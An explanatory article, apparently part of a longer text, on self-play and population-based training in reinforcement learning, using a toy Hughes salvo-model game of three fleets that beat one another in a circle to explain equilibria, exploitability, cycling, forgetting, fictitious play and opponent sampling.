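# Self-play and population-based training in strategy games, and what naval combat simulations show about strategic diversity

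## What is self-play, and how can a fleet battle be written as a game?

Self-play trains a computer program to play a competitive game by having it play against copies of itself. The program needs no human teacher and no library of expert games, only the rules and a very large number of matches. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro described in 1994, reached champion level this way, and later programs did the same in chess, Go and several video games (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Population methods are related, but they train a set of different players against one another.

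Whether such training finds one good strategy or several depends on both the method and the game. Some games have a single best strategy. In others, called non-transitive games, the strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A battle between missile-armed fleets can be either kind, and a very small model of one is enough to introduce most of the ideas needed to understand the subject.

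### Learning from reward

The agent (the program that makes the decisions) learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It observes something about its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Nobody shows it the right action, so it tries different ones and shifts towards those that bring more reward. In a board game the reward usually arrives only at the end, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the agent has to work out over many games which of its moves mattered. It also has to keep trying moves that look inferior, because some may turn out to be better.

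The quantity that training pushes up is the expected return, the average over many games of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action from what it observes, often with some randomness. A policy for rock-paper-scissors is three probabilities, while a policy for commanding a fleet has to turn every radar picture into an order throughout a battle. Game theorists call a complete policy a strategy, so two policies trained in the same naval simulator are two strategies in the same game, even if each involves thousands of small decisions.

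### From wargame to simulation

In a wargame, two teams of people decide what orders to give, and umpires or a set of rules determine what happens. By military custom, blue is one's own side and red is the opposing side. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, traces the use of formulas to work out results back to 1902, when Lieutenant J. V. Chase of the US Navy wrote equations for gun battles so that the Naval War College could calculate outcomes in its wargames.

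A computer combat simulation only calculates a result from the inputs it is given. Separate software, either a fixed script or a learned policy, makes any decisions the battle requires. Self-play needs this kind of simulation because it may take millions of battles, too many for human officers to play.

The drawback is that the agent learns only about the simulation. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, had little faith in the predictive power of detailed combat models. He cites a 1990 thesis by T. R. Beall that tested simple equations against historical sea battles. The equations reproduced the battles well once Beall entered which ships had fired, when, at whom, and how often they hit. Hughes argues that a model of any complexity would fail without those facts, which nobody knows before the battle. He concluded that one should use the simplest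 model that captures the essential dynamics, to explore how the parts interact rather than to forecast the outcome.

### The salvo model

Hughes's own model treats a missile battle as one pulse of fire from each side. Let side A have A ships and side B have B ships. Each B ship fires β well-aimed missiles, each A ship can shoot down a₃ missiles, and it takes a₁ hits to put one A ship out of action. The fraction of A's ships that B's salvo puts out of action is then

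ΔA/A = (βB − a₃A) / (a₁A)

and swapping the roles gives B's losses. With the totals for each fleet in place of the figures per ship, this becomes

share of a fleet lost = (enemy shots − own interceptions) / hits the fleet can absorb

A result below 0 counts as 0, because spare interceptors do not repair ships, and a result above 1 counts as 1, because a fleet cannot lose more ships than it has. "Lost" here means out of action for the rest of the battle. Hughes estimates that sinking a ship takes perhaps two to four times as much ordnance as putting it out of action.

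The subtraction rests on the strong assumption that defenders stop every good shot until they are saturated, after which every good shot hits. Hughes also assumes that the attacker spreads its shots evenly over the targets, that both fleets are within range, and that damage weakens a force in proportion to the hits it takes. These assumptions are crude, but Wills (2022) reports that the equations have become a standard way of understanding cruise missile combat. Hughes sketched the model in a 1986 book, and the journal version, *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995), set it out as a way to compare forces of equal cost.

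### Three fleets in a circle

We can apply the formula to three fleets, using invented numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A shot costs 1 unit of money, an interception 0.75, and the capacity to absorb one hit 0.4375.

| Fleet | Shots | Interceptions | Hits absorbed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 18 | 0 | 20 | 18 + 0 + 8.75 = 26.75 |
| Guard | 6 | 16 | 20 | 6 + 12 + 8.75 = 26.75 |
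| Light | 17 | 6 | 12 | 17 + 4.5 + 5.25 = 26.75 |

All fleets cost the same, as Hughes advises, so none wins merely by being more expensive. Both sides fire at the same moment, so neither can weaken the other's salvo by hitting first.

When Guard meets Attack, Guard's interceptors stop 16 of Attack's 18 shots. The other 2 hit, so Guard loses 2/20, or 10%. Attack has no interceptors, so all 6 of Guard's shots hit and Attack loses 6/20, or 30%. Guard wins by 20 percentage points.

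Light and Guard do much less damage to each other. Light stops all 6 of Guard's shots and loses nothing. Guard stops 16 of Light's 17 shots and loses 5% from the one that hits, so Light wins by 5 points.

Attack against Light is close to mutual destruction. All 17 of Light's shots hit Attack, which can absorb 20, so Attack loses 85%. Light stops 6 of Attack's 18 shots and is hit by the other 12, which is all it can absorb, so it loses 100%. Attack wins by 15 percentage points.

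So Guard beats Attack, Light beats Guard, and Attack beats Light. The cycle comes from the subtraction in the formula. Light's 6 interceptions are just enough against Guard's small salvo and far too few against Attack's large one. Guard can reduce either salvo, but it has so few missiles that it damages only a fleet with no defence. Hughes met a related difficulty when he varied his model's inputs. More ships were always an advantage, but he found no consistent preference among striking power, interception and the ability to absorb hits, because the value of each depended on the others.

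### The payoff matrix and best responses

A payoff matrix is a table giving the result of every strategy against every other. Here each entry is the row fleet's margin in percentage points, which is the share the enemy loses minus the share the row fleet loses.

| | against Attack | against Guard | against Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 0 | −20 | +15 |
| **Guard** | +20 | 0 | −5 |
| **Light** | −15 | +5 | 0 |

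The game is zero-sum because one side's gain in this table is always the other side's loss. This depends as much on how the battle is scored as on the battle itself. Hughes preferred a ratio, the enemy's fractional loss divided by one's own, but warned that it becomes unreliable when a defence can stop more than the enemy fires or a salvo does more damage than there are ships to take it. The ratio can't be calculated for the battle between Light and Guard, because Light loses nothing and the calculation would require dividing by zero. The two scores produce the same winners but different margins, and the margins matter for what follows.

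The same kind of table works for learned policies. Researchers play every policy against every other many times and record the average results. They can then treat each policy as a single row, regardless of how it chooses its moves.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. Reading down each column shows that Guard is the best response to Attack, Light to Guard, and Attack to Light. No fleet is a best response to itself, so a commander who always sends the same fleet will lose to an opponent who notices and sends the best response to it.

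### The equilibrium

The solution is a mixed strategy, a choice among several strategies with fixed probabilities. The commander draws lots in secret before each battle and sends whichever fleet comes up. Building one fleet out of parts of all three would instead create a fourth design, with its own row and column. A fleet blended in the proportions derived below would have 13 shots, 9 interceptions and 16 hits absorbed, at the same cost of 26.75. By the formula, it would beat Attack and Light and draw with Guard, so the circle exists only because the choice is limited to the original three fleets.

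A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player and possibly mixed, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one. John von Neumann had already shown in 1928 that every such two-player zero-sum game has a single value, the average result that each side can guarantee itself against the best possible opposition. In the fleet game, both commanders choose from the same set of strategies, so the value is zero.

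Let a, g and l be the probabilities of sending Attack, Guard and Light. Against an opponent who mixes in this way, the three fleets score on average:

- Attack: −20g + 15l
- Guard: 20a − 5l
- Light: −15a + 5g

If any of these were above zero, the other side would send that fleet every time. A mixture that uses all three fleets must therefore make every line zero. Guard's line gives l = 4a and Light's line gives g = 3a. Since the probabilities add to 1, a = 1/8. The equilibrium is Attack 1/8, Guard 3/8 and Light 1/2.

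We can check this by putting the numbers back in. Attack scores −20 × 3/8 + 15 × 1/2 = −7.5 + 7.5 = 0. Guard scores 20 × 1/8 − 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 − 2.5 = 0. Light scores −15 × 1/8 + 5 × 3/8 = −1.875 + 1.875 = 0.

Light gets half the lottery, despite its total loss to Attack, because it beats Guard by only 5 points. Guard gains 20 points whenever it meets Attack and loses only 5 whenever it meets Light, so it takes four parts of Light to cancel what Guard gains from one part of Attack. In a three-way circle like this one, each fleet's share is proportional to the margin of the battle between the other two: 5 for Attack, 15 for Guard and 20 for Light.

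Playing the equilibrium is safe, but it doesn't exploit a predictable opponent. If the opponent always chooses Attack, the equilibrium lottery still averages zero, while a commander who switched to Guard would win every battle by 20 points.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that safety. It is how much a best-responding opponent can win against the strategy, beyond the value of the game. Always sending Attack has an exploitability of 20 points, always sending Light 15, always sending Guard 5, and the equilibrium lottery 0. With three fleets, the best response is easy to find from the table. In a game as large as a naval simulator, nobody can compute the true best response, so researchers train an opponent to look for weaknesses and measure how much it wins. The result is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might have won more.

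### Why an average score misleads

Ranking the fleets by their average results does not show which ones matter most in the equilibrium. Over the three columns of the table, counting the draw against its own kind, Guard averages +5 points, Attack −1.7 and Light −3.3. Light has the lowest average but the largest share of the equilibrium. It is also the only fleet that beats Guard, so scrapping it for its low average would leave no fleet that does.

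A design's average score depends on which opponents are in the pool. Against a pool of eight fleets in the equilibrium proportions (one Attack, three Guards and four Lights), every design averages zero. Adding one more opponent to these eight can put any of the three designs on top, even though the fleets themselves don't change. A second Attack gives Guard the best average, a fourth Guard gives Light the best, and a fifth Light gives Attack the best.

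Elo ratings, the chess system that gives each player one number based on wins and losses, have the same problem. One number per player can only describe a ranking, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that transitivity is what allows strategies to be ranked. If strategies beat each other in a circle, describing the game requires the whole table of results between them.

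### The simplest self-play loop

The most basic form of self-play, which Zhang and colleagues call vanilla self-play, starts with some policy, perhaps one that acts at random. The policy plays many games against a frozen copy of itself, while reinforcement learning adjusts it to win more often. A frozen copy of the improved policy then becomes the new opponent, and the process repeats.

In each round, the learner searches for a best response to the latest version of itself. Its opponent is therefore always about as strong as it is, so it always has something to learn. This works well when strategies have a clear order from weak to strong, but when they form a circle, as the three fleets do, training can cycle through the same strategies. A common variation keeps old copies in a pool and draws opponents from it as well as using the latest version.

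In the strict sense, self-play means that an agent trains against current or earlier versions of itself. One policy can play both sides only if they have the same role, as when both commanders pick from the same three fleets. If red attacks a convoy and blue defends it, two policies have to learn against each other. Albrecht and colleagues note that some writers also call this self-play, provided that both sides use the same learning algorithm.

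Hernandez (2022), in *Opponent Awareness at all levels of the Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Stack*, tested several self-play schemes in two-player zero-sum games and found that the sequence of opponents an agent faces greatly affects how it learns. This is the main reason for training with populations.

### Two meanings of population-based training

Unfortunately the term "population-based training" has two meanings, and they concern different problems.

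In the narrow sense, population-based training is a method for tuning the settings of a training run, such as the size of each correction to a neural network. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it under the abbreviation PBT. Many copies of a network train side by side with different settings. The method periodically compares their performance, overwrites a weak copy with the network and settings of a stronger one, changes those settings slightly at random, and continues training. It doesn't need opponents, and the paper applied it to English-to-German translation as well as video games.

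Albrecht and colleagues use the term in a wider sense, for any method that trains policies against a distribution of other policies, including past versions of themselves. This sense depends on whom an agent plays against, and the settings of the training run may stay the same throughout.

A project can combine the two, but PBT in the narrow sense does not by itself keep strategies different, because it copies whatever scores well. If the population were the three fleets and the score were the average margin, the copying step would overwrite Light with Guard, leaving nothing in the population that could beat Guard.

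## Why does an agent trained against itself go in circles or collapse?

Self-play makes steady progress only if beating the newest version of an agent also means beating all the older ones, which isn't the case in the three-fleet game.

Suppose a learner starts by always sending Attack, then repeatedly switches to the best response to its own last choice. It moves to Guard and wins by 20 points, then to Light and wins by 5, then back to Attack and wins by 15. It has beaten its predecessor at every step, by 40 points in total, but is no harder to beat than when it started. A chart of its cumulative gains would rise another 40 points with each cycle.

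Choosing fleets by lottery doesn't by itself stop the cycling. If the latest policy sends each fleet a third of the time, Guard averages +5 against it and the other two fleets average less than zero, so the best response is to send Guard every time. Even the equilibrium lottery doesn't keep the learner at equilibrium, because all three fleets score zero against it. Each is therefore a best response, including Attack, which the next opponent can beat by 20 points. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in smaller steps, but each step still moves towards whatever beats the current opponent.

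### Four different failures

Cycling means that training keeps returning to strategies it has already been through, as the fleet commander does.

Forgetting means that the current policy loses to an old opponent that an earlier version could beat. The circling commander forgets because Guard beat Attack, but its successor, Light, loses to Attack. Forgetting can also happen when the strategies don't beat each other in a circle. A single policy might be able to handle both surprise raids and long-range duels, but if its recent opponents never raid, updates to the network can overwrite its skill against raids.

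Training can also settle too early. If the learner never tries Light, Guard beats or draws with every strategy it has tried, so it stays with Guard until an opponent sends Light and wins by 5 points. In a game with a single best strategy, training should settle on it. Settling is a fault only when the strategy is exploitable and no opponent in training has discovered how to exploit it.

Finally, when the two sides have different roles or options, such as a convoy and its attackers, one side's results can collapse while the other's improve. A side that loses nearly every game gets almost the same reward whatever it tries, so it has little to learn from.

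### Separating skill from circles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed how to split a game into a part that self-play handles well and a part that it doesn't. Write φ(v, w) for the average result of strategy v against strategy w, with positive numbers for a win by v. If both players choose from the same strategies and the game is zero-sum, then φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w), and every such game is a sum of two parts:

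φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

Here f(v) is a rating, the average of φ(v, w) over all opponents w. The bracket is the transitive part, the difference between the two strategies' ratings. The remainder, c(v, w), is the cyclic part. It averages zero over all opponents for every strategy, so a strategy that gains from this part against some opponents loses as much against others.

The ratings of the three fleets are their average margins: −1.7 for Attack, +5 for Guard and −3.3 for Light. The split then looks like this:

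| Battle | Margin | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard against Attack | +20 | +6.7 | +13.3 |
| Light against Guard | +5 | −8.3 | +13.3 |
| Attack against Light | +15 | +1.7 | +13.3 |

The uneven margins combine differences in rating with an even game of rock-paper-scissors worth 13.3 points a battle. On ratings alone Guard would beat Light by 8.3 points, but the cyclic part favors Light by 13.3, so Light wins by 5.

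In a purely transitive game, any change that improves an agent's result against one opponent raises f, and so improves its result against all of them. Balduzzi and colleagues note that the choice of opponent therefore does not affect which strategy is best. The choice still matters in practice when the result is a win or a loss, because an agent that already beats a weak opponent almost every time gets hardly any signal from further improvement. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponents are evenly matched, but it does not address the cyclic part of a game.

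The split depends on how much weight each opponent gets. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the same idea to preferences in language-model training, proves that the split is unique when all opponents count equally. If we instead weight the fleets by their equilibrium proportions, all three ratings become zero and the entire table counts as cyclic. The share of skill in a game therefore depends partly on the strategies in the pool.

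A cyclic part also doesn't prove that there is a cycle. Suppose A beats B and C by 1 point each, while B beats C by 10. The players rank A, B, C, but B has a higher average than A, and the formula puts the mismatch between averages and results into the cyclic part. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that in games like this one, Elo ratings can rank a player above someone who usually beats them.

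Balduzzi and colleagues also tested self-play against three population methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides 10 coins among 3 areas and tries to have the most coins in the most areas. Self-play did worst when judged by its final agent, but it slightly outdid two of the three population methods when judged by all the agents it had produced along the way. It had therefore found useful strategies in Blotto and then dropped them. In a second allocation game, self-play came last even when judged by all its agents.

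### Circles in a training record

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, recorded this process in a neural network. Their game was ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, in which each player remembers the last three rounds and the higher total wins. Repetition lets a player exploit an opponent's habits. For each of several training schemes, they saved 100 copies of the network during training and estimated the win rate of every copy against every other from 30 games.

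Under plain self-play, each copy tended to beat the one just before it, but almost every copy switched back and forth between winning and losing against the other copies, both older and newer. If the agent had improved steadily, each copy would have beaten all the earlier ones and lost to all the later ones. The plain self-play agent also moved in circles on a map that placed similar games close together.

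Forgetting was clearest when the agent trained only against the more recent half of its saved copies. It tended to beat copies inside that window and lose to those just outside it. An agent that trained against its whole history improved almost steadily. PSRO, which grows a population by repeatedly adding a best response to a mixture of its members, did less well. Copies after the 37th lost to copies 20 to 26, and the losses grew as training went on.

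Each of these tables comes from a single training run, though Hernandez and colleagues describe the behaviour as representative. With 30 games per pair, two evenly matched copies could easily score 40% or 60%, so only the broad pattern means much. The game is also close to purely cyclic, so the experiment shows that a network will follow a cycle where one exists, but not how common cycles are in richer games.

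### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed an answer for the games that people play. They compared the strategies in such a game to a spinning top, where height is skill and the width at each height is the amount of non-transitivity among strategies of about that skill. The top is narrow at both ends and widest somewhere in the middle.

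The idea is that players can be mediocre in many different ways. Middling players have different strengths and weaknesses, so a style that exploits one opponent's weaknesses may fail against another's. The best players have few weaknesses left, so skill decides more of their games. There are also few ways to be among the worst players, because losing to everybody is difficult. Even a player who moves at random will beat another random player about half the time, so a strategy that always loses has to choose bad moves consistently.

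Czarnecki and colleagues measure the width by computing the equilibrium of the payoff matrix and putting all the strategies it uses into a first group. They remove that group, compute the equilibrium of the remaining strategies, and repeat until none are left. If there are several equilibria, they use the most evenly spread one. The order of the groups represents skill, and the size of each group represents non-transitivity.

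The three fleets form one group. Adding the blended fleet, which beats Attack and Light and draws with Guard, produces three groups. The blended fleet and Guard are in the first, Attack is in the second, and Light is in the third. Light still beats Guard, two groups above it, because the ranking holds between whole groups, not between every pair of members.

The team applied this method to nine games, and all of them showed the spinning-top shape. The games were 3×3 Hex, Go and Quoridor (each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards), Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, a reversed tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses, and StarCraft II. For each board game, they generated about 2,000 computer players by varying how far a search program looked ahead, its random choices, and whether it tried to win or to lose. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 players per game. For StarCraft, they used results from 900 agents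 produced while training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program.

The width matters because a population that is too small can go round in circles. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a population contains a whole group, any new strategy that beats every member must belong to a higher group. They also ran a simple simulation of training, which began with the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest available strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in all the games. Above a critical size, training reached the strongest strategies in almost every case.

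If the account is right, agents need the most varied opponents at middling skill and fewer as they improve. An agent that starts by imitating human experts, or that uses search to choose moves, may begin above that middle range and need a smaller population. But nobody can know the required size in advance, because calculating it exactly would mean working through the whole game.

Studies of human play give the idea some support. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, drew on more than a billion online game records and found the most non-transitivity at ratings of 1300 to 1700, where most players are. In their simulated training, populations of 50 or more converged. However, each "strategy" in their table is a rating band, which groups players of similar strength regardless of how they play. Where two bands had no games against each other, the researchers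 used the Elo prediction. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Bertrand and colleagues found that chess between highly rated players was close to fully transitive, as a narrow tip would imply, while tournament StarCraft was less so.

The general claim is weaker than the title of the spinning-top paper suggests. The board games are tiny, and the shape depends on which players the researchers generate. To find the lower half of the top, they included programs that try to lose. Their sampling may also make the tip narrower. In a game as short as tic-tac-toe, programs that search to the end play the same moves whatever their random seed, so removing duplicates reduces fifty of them to one. For StarCraft, Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the agents AlphaStar's training produced, which may not describe the game itself. Each new agent had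 learned to beat its predecessors, so the earliest ones lost to all the others even though they weren't trained to lose.

They also prove that Go contains a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, but the proof relies on highly artificial players that spell out an identity number through their moves, read the opponent's number, and then win or resign according to a table fixed in advance. A learning program may never meet such players.

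Colonel Blotto and Kuhn poker, a three-card game, don't fit the shape at all. In Blotto the groups keep growing as skill rises, because a strong player has to mix over every arrangement of its coins. Czarnecki and colleagues regard such games as tools for theorists, outside the class they describe. Excluding them makes the hypothesis hard to refute. The exception matters for fleets because dividing a fixed budget among missiles, interceptors and armour before meeting the enemy is more like Blotto than like Go.

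### When one side runs out of choices

In *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Kujur (2026) removed some of a player's actions halfway through training to study the collapse of one side. The main test was Kuhn poker, in which each player puts in one chip, gets one card, and may then pass or bet one more chip. With best play on both sides, the first player loses about 0.056 chips a hand.

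Kujur counts the situations a player can reach in which it has more than one legal action. In the harshest condition, the first player could neither bet nor call, so it had to check and then fold to any bet. In a milder one, it could not open with a bet but could still choose between calling and folding. The table gives the first player's average result per hand after the change, and the count of choices ignores which card the player holds.

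| Choices left | Learning by self-play | Fixed equilibrium policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.926 | −0.221 |
| 1 | −0.065 | −0.053 |
| 2 (no change) | −0.034 | −0.053 |

The result for zero choices follows almost entirely from the rules. The opponent's best reply is to bet every time and take the first player's chip. These learners made 15% of their moves at random, and half of those were passes, so a fully trained opponent would bet 92.5% of the time. The other 7.5% of hands go to a showdown, where the first player breaks even on average. The first player's expected loss is therefore 0.925 chips per hand, within a thousandth of what Kujur measured.

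Most of the first player's losses come from the opponent's continued learning. When Kujur froze the learned policies at the moment the first player's choices were removed, that player lost only 0.141 a hand. The paper calls the cause "co-adaptation", but a player with no choices can't adapt, so only the opponent learns anything useful. Giving the first player its actions back restored its results to about their old level.

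The sharp jump between zero choices and one is also partly due to Kuhn poker itself. The game has an optimal strategy in which the first player never opens with a bet, so the first player can lose that option without doing any worse. In general, by Kujur's formula, a remaining choice protects a player in proportion to how often it comes up and how much it is worth, so one that rarely matters would give little protection.

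The other games fit this reading. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with 24,576 distinct decision situations, a player who could no longer make claims but could still decide when to challenge lost only 0.032 a game. A player forced to make the lowest legal move every time lost 0.524. Kujur tried six learning algorithms on the zero-choice version of Kuhn poker, and the first player lost between 0.5 and 0.994 a hand with each one.

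Under PSRO with a population of five policies, the player without choices still lost 0.418 a hand, averaged over three runs, compared with 0.927 under self-play. No training method could have prevented the loss, because a player that must always check and fold has no defence. The smaller loss only means that its opponents weren't making the best reply every time. Kujur writes that larger populations help, but the reported losses rise with population size, from 0.275 with three policies to 0.418 with five and 0.598 with fifteen. A larger population may exploit the player without choices more thoroughly.

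### Why a 50% win rate against oneself proves nothing

A policy that plays an exact copy of itself, with both copies taking each role equally often, must break even on average. In the notation above, φ(v, v) = −φ(v, v), so φ(v, v) = 0. If a draw counts as half a win, a random player and a perfect player both score 50% against themselves. The score therefore stays at 50% even when a policy is cycling, is forgetting, or has settled on a strategy that a new opponent could easily beat.

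In a zero-sum game, the two sides' combined winnings stay at zero even when one side collapses. In Kujur's main experiments, a single agent played both seats. Its winnings across the two seats added up to zero on every hand, while the first seat's average fell from −0.04 to −0.93. Separate results for each seat show the collapse immediately.

Testing each policy against its immediate predecessor helps little, because the circling fleet commander passes that test every time. A rating calculated from many saved copies can also mislead. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that Elo's errors can grow quickly when the pool contains near-identical agents, as successive copies from one training run often are.

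Playing all the saved copies against each other, as Hernandez and colleagues did, can expose cycling and forgetting, but not a weakness that no saved copy can exploit. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a strategy that looks simply inferior may belong to a circle that nobody has seen in full. For example, if a learner has met only Attack and Guard, Attack looks inferior, and the circle doesn't show up until somebody tries Light.

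## How do past opponents and regularisation stop the cycling?

Plain self-play cycles because each new policy only has to beat the one before it. Training against the agent's whole history counters this by making the average of its policies converge. Penalising the agent for moving away from a reference policy can make the latest policy itself converge.

### Fictitious play

George Brown described the first remedy, fictitious play, in 1951. In each round, a player counts how often the opponent has used each strategy so far, treats those frequencies as a mixed strategy, and plays the best response to it. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the players' frequencies approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game.

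Suppose both commanders start with the Attack fleet. Each keeps a running total of what every fleet would have scored against the opponent's choices so far, then picks the fleet with the highest total, keeping the current one if it is tied for the lead. After one round of Attack, the totals are 0 for Attack, 20 for Guard and −15 for Light, so both switch to Guard. Each round of Guard adds 5 to Light's total and leaves Guard's unchanged. After seven rounds the two are tied at 20, so the commanders choose Guard an eighth time, which puts Light ahead at 25. Attack's total has fallen to −160 by then. Each round of Light adds 15 to it, so the commanders return to Attack after 13 rounds of Light.

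| Cycle | Attack run | Guard run | Light run | Average so far (Attack / Guard / Light) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 13 | 4.5% / 36.4% / 59.1% | 1.59 |
| 2 | 5 | 22 | 32 | 7.4% / 37.0% / 55.6% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 10 | 38 | 53 | 8.8% / 37.4% / 53.8% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 15 | 52 | 72 | 9.7% / 37.4% / 53.0% | 0.47 |

The equilibrium is 12.5% Attack, 37.5% Guard and 50% Light. The commanders still cycle through the fleets in the same order as in plain self-play, but they stay with each fleet for longer as the history grows, because a longer history takes longer to outweigh. The average of their choices becomes harder to exploit, but the latest choice is always a single fleet and is as easy to exploit as before.

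To use the average, a commander has to pick a past round at random before each battle and send the fleet from that round. The same works for learned policies. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes drawing one stored policy at the start of a game and keeping it until the end.

Convergence can be very slow. Between the second and fourth cycles, exploitability halved while the number of rounds rose fourfold, from 81 to 321. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at least this fast in all zero-sum games, and later work confirmed it for games of the rock-paper-scissors type. But *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten strategies in which halving the error takes about eight times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of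 Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then proves that this factor can be arbitrarily large. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, there is a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies in which the error after t rounds shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/k). At k = 8 the game has 76 strategies, and halving the error takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many rounds.

Some games also have many equilibria. Moon (2026) shows in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that in some of these games the averages approach the set of equilibria without settling on any one of them.

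### Fictitious play with neural networks

In a poker game or a naval simulator, nobody can keep a running total for every strategy. The agent has to learn its best response, and averaging the weights of two neural networks does not average their behaviour. Neural fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and Silver (2016) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, gets around this with two networks and two memories for each agent:

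1. Before each game, the agent decides which network will play. With probability 0.1 it uses the best-response network, and otherwise the average network.
2. It stores every move and its result in the first memory, which holds only recent experience. If the best-response network is playing, the agent also stores each situation and the action chosen in the second memory.
3. The best-response network trains on the first memory by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the return from each possible action.
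4. The average network trains on the second memory, learning to predict which action the best-response network chose.

Once the second memory is full, new entries replace old ones at random, at a rate that leaves every entry ever made equally likely to remain. The average network therefore imitates the best responses from the whole of training. When Heinrich and Silver replaced this memory with one that kept only recent behaviour, training diverged.

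The value of 0.1 is a compromise. At 0, the best-response network would never play, so the average network would have nothing to imitate. At 1, the agent would always face the latest best response, as in plain self-play. Progress stalled at 0.5.

In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, the method reached an exploitability of 0.06. An exact version that worked through the whole game typically needed about 1,000 iterations to reach the same level. Ordinary Q-learning remained highly exploitable, and so did the average of its behaviour over time. Averaging therefore has to happen inside the training loop, where it changes the opponents the agent meets.

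In two-player limit Texas hold'em, the method lost to the three best programs from a 2014 competition by 14 to 52 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who folds every hand. Heinrich and Silver gave the method no poker knowledge beyond the rules, but it needed a second memory of 30 million entries.

Training best responses still takes the most compute, since each one is a separate reinforcement learning problem. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), who apply fictitious play to simulated racing and pursuit in *DiffFP*, note that limited compute forces designers to cut this training short, which fills a population with half-trained policies.

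### Choosing opponents from a pool

Many projects skip the average network and draw training opponents from a pool of saved copies. If every copy is equally likely and each new policy is a full best response to opponents drawn this way, this is fictitious play. However, designers usually deploy the last policy, which Robinson's theorem does not cover.

Uniform sampling also wastes games, because many of the old copies are far weaker than the learner, as Samvelyan (2024) points out in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*. Prioritised fictitious self-play, which DeepMind used for AlphaStar, draws opponents according to how the learner currently does against them. If x is the learner's win rate against saved opponent B, then

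probability of drawing B = f(x) / (sum of f over all saved opponents)

The function f sets the priority. Choosing f(x) = (1 − x)^p favours the opponents that beat the learner most often, and a larger p makes this stronger. Choosing f(x) = x(1 − x) favours evenly matched ones. For a pool of three opponents that the learner beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the rules give these probabilities:

| Rule | Beaten 90% of the time | Beaten 50% | Beaten 10% |
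|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 − x | 6.7% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| (1 − x)² | 0.9% | 23.4% | 75.7% |
| x(1 − x) | 20.9% | 58.1% | 20.9% |

All three prioritised rules give zero probability to an opponent that the learner always beats. The learner can then forget how to beat that opponent, and nobody will notice because the two no longer play. A simple safeguard is to split a small part of the games equally among all opponents. Reserving 10% of games for this raises the easiest opponent's share under the 1 − x rule from 6.7% to 9.3%.

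Prioritising hard opponents also gives up the guarantee of fictitious play. Suppose the pool has one of each fleet, a draw counts as half a win, and opponents are sampled by the 1 − x rule. A learner that sends Guard never meets Attack, meets Guard a third of the time and meets Light two thirds of the time. Its best response is Attack, at +3.3 points. A learner that sends Attack meets Attack a third of the time and Guard two thirds of the time, so its best response is Guard, at +6.7. If the learner switches fully each time, it will alternate between the two forever and never try Light. Real learners take smaller steps and use smoothed win rates, which may make the swings smaller, but the sampling formula doesn't rule them out.

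### Paying to move away from a reference

Regularisation leaves the opponent alone and changes what the learner maximises. With η as the strength of the penalty, the learner tries to make this as large as possible:

expected score − η × Σ π(a) log[π(a) / ρ(a)]

Here π(a) is the probability that the learner's policy gives to action a, and ρ(a) is the probability under the reference policy. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. Switching entirely to one fleet is now penalised, so the learner moves only part of the way to the best response, and with small enough steps its swings between fleets shrink over time.

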